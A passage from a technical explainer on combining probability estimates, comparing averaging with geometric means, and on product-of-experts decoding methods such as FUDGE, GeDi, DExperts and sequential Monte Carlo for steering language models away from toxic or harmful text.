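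These are weak tests of a veto, however. The Metaculus forecasts all lay between 1% and 99%, so the strongest possible objection was 1%. In a 1978 experiment by Seaver, 11 groups of four people answered 100 trivia questions. Individual estimates stayed between 5% and 95%, and the two rules performed about equally well.

Some of the advantage may also come from forecasters being underconfident, since the geometric mean usually lies further from 50% than the average does. Another test on Metaculus questions adjusted for this by making both rules' results more extreme, using the factor that worked best for each. The rules then tied on the Brier score, but the geometric mean still did better on the log score, which penalizes confident errors more heavily.

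### The case for averaging

Mennen argues that averaging is exactly right when one expert has the correct probability, the others add no information, and nobody can tell which expert it is. Averaging also suits many decisions, because the expected value of a gamble is proportional to the probability of winning.

Suppose we can choose between a guaranteed 10 units and a gamble that pays 500 units if an event happens. Two experts put the chance of the event at 10% and 0.1%. The gamble is worth about 25 units if we average their estimates but only about 5 if we take the geometric mean, so we should accept it only if we use the average. If the second expert had said 0.0000001%, the gamble would still be worth about 25 units under the average. Under the geometric mean it would be worth about 0.005, and even a prize 1,000 times as large wouldn't justify it. If the second expert had said exactly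 zero, the geometric mean would also be zero, and no prize would justify the gamble even though the first expert gives the event a 10% chance.

The same reasoning applies to dangers, where a veto can work against safety. If one surveyor gives a building a 50% chance of collapsing tonight and another says one in a trillion, the geometric mean is about one in a million. Few people would sleep there on that basis. The second surveyor's near-zero has vetoed the belief that the building is dangerous rather than the decision to enter it.

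Averaging can also fail. A reader of Mennen's post imagined nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth who puts it at 1 in 10. The average is about 1 in 100, which makes a cheap ticket look like an excellent purchase. The geometric mean of the odds is about 1 in 20 million. Here the low estimates are well founded and the outlier is wrong, but we can't tell that from the numbers alone.

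Overconfidence is the main danger for the geometric mean. Mennen points out that one unreliable source among many can move the average probability only slightly but can move the average log odds without limit. If nine experts say 50% and a tenth says 10⁻²⁰, the average is 45% and the geometric mean is about 1%. The tenth expert may have calculated 10⁻²⁰ correctly from assumptions that have a far greater chance of being wrong. A floor on the experts' values would limit the damage. Carvalho and colleagues note that an analyst can also exclude an expert whose distribution is too narrow, but that requires a judgement from outside the pooling rule.

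A low probability need not reflect strong evidence, either. Mennen compares two experts who predict 20 coin flips. The first gives every possible sequence the same probability, about 1 in a million. The second gives one particular sequence 10% and spreads the rest evenly. The second expert makes the striking claim, even though the first gives that sequence a far lower probability. The equal-weight geometric mean gives that sequence only 0.03%, while the average gives it 5%. A plain product would leave it at 10%.

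Elkin and Pettigrew add an argument from consent. If a group distribution is not a mixture of the members' distributions, there is an alternative that every member expects to be more accurate, by any of a standard family of accuracy measures. This counts against the geometric mean when the members have to stand behind the group's opinion, as when a court holds a company responsible for what its board believed. It matters less to someone who consults several experts only to form their own opinion.

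### What Hinton's inequality guarantees

Hinton's result that the geometric mean does at least as well as the average expert also holds for each outcome separately. Let an expert's log loss be −log pᵢ(x), where x is the outcome that turns out to be true. Taking logarithms of the geometric mean P gives

−log P(x) = w₁ × (−log p₁(x)) + … + wₙ × (−log pₙ(x)) + log Z

The weighted terms add up to the experts' average loss, and log Z is never positive, so P's loss is never higher than that average.

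The mixture's loss can't exceed the experts' average loss either, because a weighted arithmetic mean is never smaller than the corresponding geometric mean before rescaling. The inequality therefore gives no reason to prefer multiplication to averaging.

The two rules do better in different cases. In the earlier example, one expert gave outcomes A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the other gave them 0.0001, 0.5 and 0.4999.

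| True outcome | Experts' average loss | Geometric mean | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.86 | 4.38 | 1.20 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| C | 1.50 | 1.02 | 1.20 |

The geometric mean improves on the average expert by 0.48 whichever outcome is true. No other distribution can guarantee a larger improvement, because it would have to give every outcome a higher probability than the geometric mean does, which is impossible when both distributions sum to one. The mixture gains little if the second expert is right to nearly rule out A, but a great deal if A is true. If C is impossible, the geometric mean has a lower expected loss than the mixture only when the probability of A is below about 12%.

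If an expert assigns the true outcome a probability of exactly zero, the inequality gives no useful bound and the geometric mean's loss is infinite. The mixture's loss still exceeds the best expert's by at most −log w, where w is that expert's weight. With two equally weighted experts, that limit is about 0.69.

The answer also depends on how the score penalizes errors. Elkin and Pettigrew explain that, under squared error, the equal-weight average is the only rule that always does at least as well as the average expert. A forecast of zero for an event that happens has a squared error of one but an infinite log loss.

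### Shared and independent evidence

The right answer also depends on how the experts reached their probabilities, which the probabilities don't show. Suppose two experts both give an event 25%. If they rely on the same evidence and read it the same way, the group should say 25% too. If they started at 50% and each found separate evidence against the event, Mennen calculates that the group should say 10%, because each piece of evidence reduces the odds to a third of their previous value. If they started at 10% and each found separate evidence for the event, the group should say 50%.

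The average and the geometric mean give 25% in all three cases. The plain product gives 10%, which is correct only in the second case. Dietrich and List therefore recommend the geometric mean when the experts share all their information, and multiplication when each has only private information beyond a common background. When multiplying, they correct for the common prior, much as Kittler and colleagues did.

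Elkin and Pettigrew illustrate the difference with a coin of unknown bias. One person sees 20 heads in 100 tosses, and another sees 80 heads in 200 different tosses. Multiplying their opinions about the bias uses all the evidence, 100 heads in 300 tosses, but double-counts any prior they share. The equal-weight geometric mean counts the prior once but gives the same result as seeing only 50 heads in 150 tosses. If both had watched the same 100 tosses, the geometric mean would be correct, and the product would count each toss twice.

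How strong a veto should be depends on whether the experts' evidence is independent. Suppose two experts each start with even odds on an outcome and end at 100 to 1 against it. Multiplying their odds gives 10,000 to 1 against, which is right if they investigated independently but far too extreme if they read the same report. The geometric mean gives 100 to 1 against, which makes the veto too weak if they investigated independently.

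Multiplication also has the advantage of giving the same result whatever order someone consults the experts in. If someone starts at 50% and takes the equal-weight geometric mean after each opinion, hearing 10% and then 0.1% leads to 1.8%, while the opposite order leads to 5.6%. The plain product gives about 0.01% in either order. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, find that the product rule, known as "upco" for a single yes-or-no question, also keeps the order irrelevant when each change of opinion carries over to related beliefs.

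In practice, experts often share some but not all of their evidence. Dietrich and List conclude that neither rule is justified if some experts have information in common that the rest lack, and that multiplication is also unjustified if the experts' private evidence is correlated. A correct rule would then have to account for what each expert learned and from what source.

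## How is multiplication used to steer the text a model writes?

Bayes' rule tells us what to multiply when we want a language model to write only a certain kind of text, such as non-toxic text. Given the text so far, the probability that x is the next token, on condition that the finished text will be acceptable, is

p(x | acceptable) = p(x) × p(acceptable | x) / Z

The base model supplies p(x), the probability that x comes next. A classifier supplies p(acceptable | x), its estimate of the chance that the finished text will be acceptable if x comes next. Researchers call multiplying the two guided decoding, because it changes the probabilities while the model is writing ("decoding"), without retraining the model.

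The classifier's factor lies between 0 and 1, so before rescaling it can lower a token's value but never raise it. Suppose the base model gives two tokens 0.8 and 0.2, and the classifier gives them 0.01 and 0.9. The products are 0.008 and 0.18, which rescale to about 4% and 96%. The second token's probability rises only because the first token's value fell by a larger factor. As with any expert in a product, only the ratio between the classifier's values matters, so a classifier that rates every option equally badly has no effect.

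### Classifiers that look ahead

If the classifier's estimates were exact, guided decoding would give the same distribution as generating complete texts and keeping each one with the probability the classifier assigns to it. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, note that discarding finished texts can be very inefficient, so they apply the classifier at every token. They train it on every prefix of each labelled text, so that it learns to predict from an unfinished text whether the whole text will have the desired property.

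In one test, Yang and Klein asked for the second line of a rhyming couplet, given the first line of the couplet that ends each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. The new line had to rhyme, keep the metre, and end a sentence. They multiplied the probabilities of the language model GPT-2 Medium by those of three classifiers, one per requirement. GPT-2 alone never met all three requirements, while the guided version met them 44% of the time.

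They say the method cannot guarantee the desired property, partly because the classifier only approximates the true probability. They also point out that a hard rule could have succeeded every time on this task, because a program can reject any word that breaks the metre or rhyme as soon as it appears. Properties such as topic and formality usually have no such word-by-word test, so they have to be steered with a soft veto.

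An ordinary classifier has to examine each candidate token separately, which is slow with a vocabulary of tens of thousands. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by using a language model trained on labelled text. The model predicts the next token under the desired label and again under the undesired one, and Bayes' rule converts the two predictions into a classifier probability for every token at once.

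GeDi also strengthens the veto by raising the classifier's probability to a power. At a power of 30, which later researchers used to test GeDi on toxic text, a token with a 99% chance of being acceptable keeps 74% of its value. A token with a 90% chance keeps 4%, and one with a 50% chance keeps about a billionth. Yang and Klein chose not to raise the probability to a power because the result no longer follows Bayes' rule.

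Finally, GeDi gives the tokens that the classifier rates lowest a probability of exactly zero. This gives the classifier a hard but limited veto. In the same tests, the filter always kept tokens rated above 80% and had to leave at least 20% of the reweighted probability in place.

### Experts and anti-experts

The method DExperts, short for "decoding-time experts", multiplies language models directly instead of first turning them into a classifier. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, combined a base model with an expert trained on desirable text and an anti-expert trained on undesirable text. If z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the three models, the combined distribution is

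p(x) = softmax(z + α × (z⁺ − z⁻))

In terms of probabilities, this is

p(x) = p_base(x) × (p⁺(x) / p⁻(x))^α / Z

α sets the strength of the steering. If the expert and the anti-expert give a token the same probability, the ratio is one and the token keeps its base value before rescaling. The formula is a product of experts with weights of 1, α and −α. These weights sum to one, but one is negative, so the result is not a geometric mean and the earlier bound on risk does not apply.

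Liu and colleagues trained one side model on the toxic public comments in a dataset and the other on the non-toxic ones. Both models learn the general style of online comments, and the ratio largely cancels it. Krause and colleagues describe the same benefit with film reviews. A model trained on them gives words like "cinematic" a high probability whether the review is positive or negative, so contrasting the two labels removes the bias towards such words.

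The following example uses a prompt from the DExperts paper, "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", where choosing "her" as the next word could lead to a description of violence. The probabilities are illustrative, and α is 2.

| Next word | Base model | Expert | Anti-expert | (Expert / anti-expert)² | Result with truncation | Result without truncation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| her | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.028 | 0.5% | 0.01% |
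| his | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 6.25 | 69.8% | 1.8% |
| a | 0.1999 | 0.399 | 0.199999 | 3.98 | 29.6% | 0.8% |
| seventeen | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 0% | 97.4% |

Truncation, explained below, removes "seventeen" before the models are combined. The product works as intended on the other three words. The expert makes "her" six times less likely than the anti-expert does, and squaring that ratio divides the word's value by 36. After rescaling, its probability is about 0.5%, down from 50%.

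### When division promotes a word

Without truncation, the nonsensical "seventeen" would have a probability of 97.4%. None of the three models gives it more than 0.1%, but the anti-expert gives it only one in a million. The division multiplies the word's value by 1,000, and squaring raises that factor to a million.

A factor that only lowers values cannot do this. GeDi's classifier probability for the first token of a text is r / (1 + r), where r is the ratio p⁺/p⁻, assuming that both labels are equally likely beforehand and ignoring GeDi's adjustable settings. For "her", r is 1/6, so the two methods use similar factors before applying any power, 0.143 for GeDi and 0.167 for DExperts. For "seventeen", r is 1,000, so GeDi would multiply by 0.999 and DExperts by 1,000.

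In DExperts, a low probability from the expert still counts against a token, but a low probability from the anti-expert counts in its favour, without limit as that probability approaches zero, so the method is not a pure veto. This is a problem because a token can be unlikely in a toxic comment for reasons unrelated to safety, such as making no sense in that position.

### Who holds the hard veto?

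Liu and colleagues prevent this kind of error by truncating the base model's distribution before they combine the models. They use nucleus sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens, added in order until their total probability reaches a threshold, here 0.9. In the example, "her" and "his" total only 0.8, so "a" is also kept, but "seventeen" is excluded. Every excluded token gets a logit of minus infinity, which amounts to a hard veto.

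Only the base model therefore has a hard veto, even though it is the component the method is supposed to correct. The safety expert can make a token on the shortlist very unlikely, but it cannot remove the token or add a safer one. Suppose the base model gives an unsafe token a probability of 0.92. Only that token passes the threshold for the shortlist, so the combined system is certain to choose it, even if the expert gave it a probability of one in a million.

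FUDGE has a milder version of the same restriction, since it considers only the base model's 200 most probable tokens at each step. A 2026 paper, *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), describes the arrangement in contrastive decoding, which contrasts a stronger language model with a weaker one:

p(x) = p_strong(x) × (p_strong(x) / p_weak(x))^β / Z

Here a token remains a candidate only if the stronger model gives it at least a set fraction of its top token's probability. If the fraction is 0.1 and the top token has a probability of 0.6, every token below 0.06 gets zero. The cut-off limits nonsense, but it also prevents the weaker model from restoring a token that the stronger one has excluded.

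### How well DExperts worked

The main experiment used GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, and 10,000 non-toxic prompts from web text. For each prompt, Liu and colleagues generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, with α set to 2. Google's Perspective API scored each continuation for toxicity from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted scores of at least 0.5 as toxic. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is higher when another language model, here the larger GPT-2 XL, assigns lower probabilities to the tokens in the text.

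| Method | Chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large alone | 0.520 | 25.45 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 0.464 | 40.61 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 60.03 |
| DExperts with only an anti-expert | 0.191 | 52.02 |
| DExperts with small side models | 0.118 | 38.20 |
| DExperts with large side models | 0.128 | 32.41 |

With large side models, DExperts cut the chance that a prompt led to at least one toxic continuation from 0.520 to 0.128, but made the text somewhat less fluent. If every continuation carried the same independent risk, these figures would correspond to about 2.9% and 0.5% per continuation, though the conversion is rough because some prompts are riskier than others.

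On its own, the non-toxic expert was almost as likely as GPT-2 to write toxic text. The reduction in toxicity came from the contrast between the expert and the anti-expert, which fits Hinton's point that an expert in a product can be a poor model by itself. Training the expert and anti-expert on only about 650 comments each was enough to reduce toxicity to about GeDi's level.

Human raters saw a smaller difference than the table suggests. When they compared single continuations, they judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10% more often than the reverse, partly because most single continuations from either system contain nothing toxic.

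The method also worked on GPT-3 Ada, which Liu and colleagues could access only through OpenAI's interface. The interface returned just the 100 most probable tokens at each step, so the method could adjust only those. The chance of a toxic continuation still fell from 0.515 to 0.111.

A separate sentiment test shows that the base model can outweigh the side models. Liu and colleagues chose prompts for which all 25 of GPT-2's continuations were negative, and tried to steer the model towards positive ones. Even with α raised to 3.2, only 36% of the continuations were positive. With only a negative anti-expert and an α of 2, the figure was 4%, so steering a model away from one kind of text does not necessarily steer it towards the opposite kind.

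*Detoxifying Text with MARCO* (Hallinan, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the expert and the anti-expert separate weights, so one can have more influence than the other. Its system rewrites toxic sentences by masking the words on which the two models disagree most and using the product to choose replacements. On a test set of everyday slights and insults, the average toxicity score fell from 0.272 to 0.141.

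### Toxicity results since 2025

In *TRACE Back from the Future*, Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025) returned to Bayes' rule and improved the classifier's ability to look ahead. They give every token in the vocabulary a weight between 0 and 1 and treat the probability that a text is acceptable as the product of its tokens' weights, so a single token with a weight near zero can nearly veto any text that contains it. To average this product over all possible continuations, they use a hidden Markov model, a simpler statistical model trained to imitate the base model, for which the average can be computed exactly.

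Because the resulting factor never exceeds one, this method avoids the promotion problem of anti-experts. On Google's Gemma 2B, with 25 continuations per prompt, the chance of at least one toxic continuation fell from 0.23 to 0.02, while perplexity rose from 15.75 to 17.68. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the model itself on pairs of better and worse outputs, reached 0.06. (Such training also has a product form, with an exponentiated reward as the second factor.)

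On GPT-2 Large, the same study reports 0.026, or 0.016 with a stronger setting, compared with 0.128 for DExperts. This comparison is unreliable because the study's score for unguided GPT-2 is 0.254, about half the 0.520 that Liu and colleagues measured, while its DExperts score is identical to theirs. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) explain in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* that such scores aren't comparable because Google often retrains Perspective API, so the same text can get a different score later. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the models on a widely used leaderboard, the ranking changed.

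Researchers will soon be unable to repeat the measurements because Perspective API will shut down on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) discusses the consequences for research that depends on the service.

Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, tested DExperts again on GPT-2 Small, with α at 1.5. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.2% to zero on a subset of the kind of prompts Liu and colleagues used. This is consistent with the earlier 0.128, because Surana and colleagues generated one continuation per prompt, while Liu and colleagues generated 25.

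On prompts designed to draw out implicit hate, such as stereotypes in polite language, 1.5% of the guided outputs were toxic. Surana and colleagues suggest that the anti-expert, trained mostly on openly toxic comments, had too few implicit examples to learn from. The anti-expert can only make text less likely if it gives that text a relatively high probability. Surana and colleagues did not run unguided GPT-2 on these prompts, however, so we can't tell how much the guidance helped. Perspective API is also poor at detecting implicit toxicity, so the true rate may be higher.

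### Safety experts for chat models

Other recent work uses similar combinations to make chat models refuse harmful requests. *A Survey on Collaborating Small and Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version that fine-tunes a small model and adds the resulting change in its logits to the logits of a large model. This multiplies the large model's probabilities by the ratio of the tuned small model's probabilities to the untuned one's, so the untuned model serves as the anti-expert. A developer can transfer the effect of safety training this way without retraining the large model. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) presents SafeInfer, which instead guides decoding with a model fine-tuned on harmful answers.

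Adding logits normally requires all the models to share a vocabulary. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *ALIGNBEAM*, remove this restriction by translating the safe model's logits into the other model's vocabulary at each step. They use the method on models that became less safe when developers fine-tuned them for a specialist field. The method substantially raised refusals of harmful prompts while keeping the loss of accuracy within practical limits. These results don't come from the product alone, because a small language model then picks the safest of several candidate continuations.

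The base model's hard veto is a problem in this setting too. Some defences choose only among tokens that both the base model and the safety expert rank highly. Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, point out that this discards the words needed for a refusal if the base model ranks them low, which is likely when an attack has succeeded. Their system tracks how often the two models agree. It usually chooses among tokens that both rank highly while agreement is high, but allows the top tokens of either model when agreement drops. It then adds the models' weighted probabilities instead of multiplying them.

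In one test of attacks on Llama 2 13B, the rate of harmful answers was 32% without a defence and 5% with the new system. An older defence that always used the shared shortlist left the rate at 31%. That defence also acted only on the first few tokens and used a differently trained expert, so the shortlist may not explain the whole difference. The new system also lowered the model's score on school mathematics problems from 32.3% to 26.5%.

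*SafeThinker* (2026) gives the safety expert even more control. If the two models' distributions differ too much, the expert alone determines the next token. Both systems therefore stop multiplying the distributions when they differ most, which is also when a veto matters.

### Reliability, cost and deployment

Products can also make a model's answers more reliable. Chan and colleagues combined pairs of prompts or pairs of models on five tasks, including database queries, mathematics problems and documents in a fixed format. The combinations generally beat the better member, except on multiple-choice questions, and products consistently beat averages. The best rule overall was the minimum, which gives each output the lower of the two members' probabilities and then rescales. Like the product, it lets either member veto an output, but the higher probability has no effect on the output's value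 before rescaling.

Speed is one obstacle to practical use. In the 2021 experiment, DExperts with large side models took 0.334 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.094 for GPT-2 alone. Surana and colleagues measured a tenfold slowdown, from 0.2 to 2 seconds, and consider it a serious barrier for chatbots and autocomplete. The slowdown comes mainly from running three models instead of one, and newer designs avoid most of it. Weng and colleagues' method takes about 1.1 times as long as the base model. Wang and colleagues' method is faster than Llama 2 13B alone, taking 0.71 times as long per token, because the small safety model drafts several tokens that the large model then checks together.

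All of these figures come from laboratory experiments, and the models that Weng, Wang, Surana, Chan and their colleagues steered or combined had at most 14 billion parameters. The figures show that product decoding can be efficient enough for practical use, but not whether any commercial system relies on it for safety.

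## Does multiplying token by token veto whole texts?

DExperts and most similar methods multiply the experts' probabilities for the next token, rescale them, choose a token, and repeat. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) calls this a local product of experts. A global product multiplies the experts' probabilities for complete texts and rescales only once. The two usually differ, and only the global product gives each expert a veto over the whole text.

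A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for each token, given the tokens before it. Before any rescaling, then, multiplying token by token gives the same value as multiplying complete texts. Let Zₜ be the total by which the local product divides at step t. For two experts and a text s of T tokens,

p₁(s) × p₂(s) = local(s) × Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T

The global product is proportional to the left side. The local product leaves out the step totals Z₁ to Z_T, so it gives too much probability to texts whose step totals are low.

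### A two-step example

Suppose two experts each assign probability 0.5 to x and 0.5 to y as the first token. After y, both assign probability 1 to c as the next token. After x, the first expert assigns 0.999 to a and 0.001 to b, and the second assigns the reverse.

| Text | First expert | Second expert | Local product | Global product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x a | 0.4995 | 0.0005 | 25% | 0.1% |
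| x b | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 25% | 0.1% |
| y c | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 99.8% |

The experts agree about the first token, so the local product generates x half the time. After x, the multiplied values of a and b are both 0.000999, and rescaling raises each to 50%. Their total before rescaling is only about 0.002 because the experts contradict each other almost completely, but by then the local product has already generated x. The global product keeps this total as a factor, so texts beginning with x get only 0.2% of the probability. With equal-weight geometric means instead of plain products, they get 5.9% globally and still 50% locally.

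Suppose the first expert is a base model, the second is a safety expert, and "x a" is a harmful text. The base model alone would write it half the time. The local product would write it one time in four, and the global product one time in 1,000. Rescaling at every step removes the effect of a disagreement that has already occurred, so the local product loses most of the veto.

A local product can still block single tokens. If the safety expert had given token a a probability of one in a million after x, the local product would make b about 1,000 times as likely as a. The local veto fails when the base model gives the safe continuation about as low a probability as the safety expert gives the unsafe one. Avoiding the unsafe continuation then requires choosing a different token earlier.

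Hinton's procedure of drawing from all the experts until their samples match shows the same difference. For the global product, each expert generates a complete text, and both start over unless the texts match. For the local product, they redraw only the current token until their draws match. After x, a match takes about 500 attempts on average, and after y it takes one, but this does not affect how often the local procedure produces x.

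Experts that disagree for reasons unrelated to safety are still a problem when whole texts are multiplied. The earlier limit on the risk of a geometric mean also holds for complete texts, but small disagreements accumulate and raise it. If Z is 0.95 at each of 100 steps, Z for the whole text is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. For a base model with a risk of 10% and a safety expert with a risk of 0.01%, this raises the limit from 0.33% (at Z = 0.95) to 53%.

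### Dead ends

Hard vetoes have the same problem. If the experts in the example had given exact ones and zeros after x, every next token would have a value of zero and the local product couldn't continue. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) give a less extreme case in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*. They asked the language model LLaMA to continue "The Fed says" without using any word of more than five letters, and masked every token that would break the rule. One continuation ran "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg". The mask allowed the token "mortg" because it has five letters, but it left no natural continuation.

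A global product shifts probability towards early tokens that make the rule easier to follow later. With the method described below, which approximates the global product, the same model continued with "it will buy $100B in debt per month" and then kept to ordinary short words.

A local product could avoid dead ends if each token's value were also multiplied by a factor measuring how much the experts agree on what can follow it. In the two-step example, multiplying the first-step value of x by 0.002 and that of y by 1 would give exactly the global result. Loula and colleagues call this factor the expected future potential, and note that computing it exactly is usually infeasible because it involves every possible continuation. A classifier trained on unfinished texts, like the one in FUDGE, is an attempt to estimate it. A plain product of two language models' next-token probabilities includes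 no such estimate.

### Physicists who are also authors

Chan and colleagues tested the difference on GPT-2 with two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". A product of the two should favour people who are both physicists and authors. They used the local product to find 200 likely completions, then scored each completion both ways. For comparison, they measured each completion's probability under a single combined prompt, "My favorite physicist and author is".

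The global product's scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the joint prompt, compared with 0.090 for the local product, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The local product gave relatively too much probability to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan", the astronomer and popular science writer. Chan and colleagues explain that a word like "a" is a likely next token under both prompts, so the local product immediately gives it a high score, even when the completion it leads to is unlikely under both.

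Part of the difference may come from the experts' uncertainty rather than their disagreement. In a plain product, a step's total is also low when the experts agree but are unsure. If both spread their probability evenly over the same 100 tokens, the total is 0.01. A global plain product therefore also gives more weight to definite completions than to vague ones, because many words can follow "a" but few surnames are likely after "Carl". In a geometric mean, only disagreement lowers the total.

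The test covers one pair of prompts and one small model. It shows that the two products can rank the same texts in almost unrelated ways, but not how often they do.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

Nobody can compute a global product over all possible texts, because there are infinitely many. Sequential Monte Carlo approximates it by writing several texts in parallel and comparing them along the way. Chan and colleagues mostly used ten texts, which the literature calls particles. With the local product as the source of new tokens, the method works as follows:

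1. Start with ten empty texts, all with the same weight.
2. Extend each unfinished text by one token drawn from the local product.
3. Multiply each text's weight by the total that the local product divided by at that step. This restores the factor that rescaling removed.
4. If the weights have become too uneven, draw ten texts from the current ten, with replacement and with chances proportional to their weights. Promising texts may now appear several times and poor ones disappear. Every text then gets the same weight again.
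5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until all the texts are complete. The weighted texts approximate the global product.

In the two-step example, about five of the ten texts begin with x and five with y. After the second token, each x text has a weight of about 0.001 and each y text has a weight of 0.5. The x texts then have about 0.2% of the total weight, which is the correct share, and resampling will almost certainly remove most or all of them.

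Step 4 uses the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Ten equal weights give 10, and the weights in the example give about 5. Chan and colleagues resampled whenever it fell below 90% of the number of texts. They also prove that drawing tokens from the local product keeps the weights as even as possible at each step.

The approximation approaches the true global product as the number of texts grows, but resampling can only copy texts that already exist, so the method is least reliable where the local product most needs correcting. If the local product begins a text safely 1% of the time, ten texts will all miss the safe beginning in about 90% of runs, and resampling will then return a bad text. Loula and colleagues cite a result that, without resampling, the number of texts needed for a good approximation grows exponentially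 with the KL divergence from the global product to the distribution that supplies the texts. If the global product puts nearly all its probability on the safe beginning, that divergence is about log 100, so roughly 100 texts are needed.

*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) trains functions to predict at each step how well a partial text will score once complete, so the method can concentrate on promising texts earlier.

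Sequential Monte Carlo also makes it practical to include slow checks in the product. A local product needs a value for every candidate token, which is impractical for a check that has to run a program, but the weights need only one value per partial text. Loula and colleagues ran unfinished Python code on a test case and gave it a weight of zero if it caused an error. The share of correct programs from Llama 3 70B rose from 21.3% to 40.7%. Most such gains came from the extra checks and the resampling rather than from restoring the step totals.

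### Accuracy by model and task

Chan and colleagues compared four rules from the family of generalised means: the minimum, the product, the mixture, and the maximum, which gives each text the higher of the experts' probabilities before rescaling. In each case, the experts were two prompts for the same model. The tasks were producing JSON documents (a structured data format) that fit a given schema, sorting words alphabetically, and writing SQL database queries. The table gives the percentage of probability on correct answers, using sequential Monte Carlo with ten texts and 100 examples per task.

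| Task | Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Minimum | Product | Mixture | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | Qwen 2.5 7B | 95.6 | 93.8 | 95.7 | 96.0 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| JSON | Phi-4 14B | 83.5 | 79.5 | 87.4 | 86.4 | 81.3 | 79.3 |
| JSON | Llama 3.1 8B | 86.3 | 84.3 | 88.9 | 88.5 | 85.1 | 83.7 |
| Sorting | Qwen 2.5 7B | 13.9 | 5.8 | 15.3 | 15.2 | 9.8 | 9.1 |
| Sorting | Phi-4 14B | 27.7 | 24.3 | 28.2 | 27.6 | 26.5 | 25.4 |
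| Sorting | Llama 3.1 8B | 38.6 | 36.5 | 42.3 | 40.9 | 37.4 | 34.7 |
| SQL | Qwen 2.5 7B | 40.0 | 53.6 | 51.2 | 50.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 |
| SQL | Phi-4 14B | 24.2 | 34.5 | 34.2 | 30.8 | 29.4 | 29.5 |
| SQL | Llama 3.1 8B | 38.4 | 36.3 | 41.9 | 41.7 | 38.2 | 37.9 |

(Another version of the paper gives slightly different figures for Llama's word sorting.)

The minimum and the product beat the mixture in all nine rows, and the minimum was the best combination in eight. The minimum also beat the better of the two prompts in seven rows, but their 95% confidence intervals overlapped in all but three of those: JSON with Phi, and sorting and SQL with Llama. On SQL with Qwen and Phi, one prompt was much worse than the other, and every combination did worse than the better prompt alone.

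Multiplying the probabilities of two different models, given the same prompt, also had mixed results. Phi and Llama together reached 41.1% on sorting, compared with 38.6% for Llama alone, and Qwen and Llama reached 55.5% on SQL, compared with 53.6% for Qwen alone. On JSON, the best pair reached 92.6%, below the 95.6% for Qwen alone. Since these models divide text into different tokens, Chan and colleagues combined their probabilities byte by byte.

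The current version of the paper adds school mathematics problems and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. MMLU was the only task on which multiplication didn't help, and a closer approximation of the global product didn't help there either. If each answer is a single letter, there is only one step, so the local and global products are the same. That could explain why the closer approximation made no difference, but not why multiplication itself didn't help.

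### Why averaging could not win

An equal mixture's accuracy is the average of its members' accuracies, so it can't exceed that of the better member. The measured results come close to this average. On JSON, Phi's two prompts average 81.5% and their mixture scored 81.3%. This limit applies to mixtures of complete texts. Most earlier systems average next-token probabilities instead, which gives a somewhat different distribution, but Chan and colleagues found that the two methods performed similarly.

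A product has no such ceiling because its accuracy depends on whether the experts make the same mistakes. Suppose two experts each give 40% probability to the correct answer, 50% to one of two wrong answers and 10% to the other. Their normalised equal-weight geometric mean gives the correct answer 47% if they favour different wrong answers, and 40% if they favour the same one. In line with this, the combinations helped mainly on examples where both prompts were moderately successful, and contributed little where one prompt already succeeded or both failed.

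### Does restoring the step totals help?

These results are stronger evidence for products over averages than for global products over local ones. For JSON with Phi, the local version of the minimum scored 85.0% and the global version 87.4%. For sorting with Llama, the local version scored higher, 45.0% against 42.3%, but the difference was within the margin of error. Chan and colleagues also estimated how closely sequential Monte Carlo had approximated the global product for each example. For products, closer approximation correlated with higher accuracy, but the average correlations were small, between 0.03 and 0.31 depending on the model and task.

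Loula and colleagues found a similarly modest effect when one of the experts was a grammar that forbids invalid text. On SQL, 55.9% of queries were correct with masking alone, and restoring the step totals raised this to 59.7%. On a planning task, restoring them made no significant difference. They suggest that the distortion may be milder for code and other formal languages than for prose, which would fit the large discrepancy in the physicist test.

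None of these experiments measured safety. A gain from 38.6% to 40.9% is useful for word sorting, but a system with that accuracy still gives most of its probability to wrong answers, and a safety veto has to work almost every time. Chan and colleagues also did not test open-ended writing or models specialised in reasoning. The two-step example suggests that global products block harmful texts that local ones let through, but the experiments did not test this.

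### The computing cost

Carrying several texts at once is expensive. Chan and colleagues measured the average time per JSON document, in seconds:

| Model | Base model alone | Local combination | Ten texts | 75 texts | Ten texts, byte by byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
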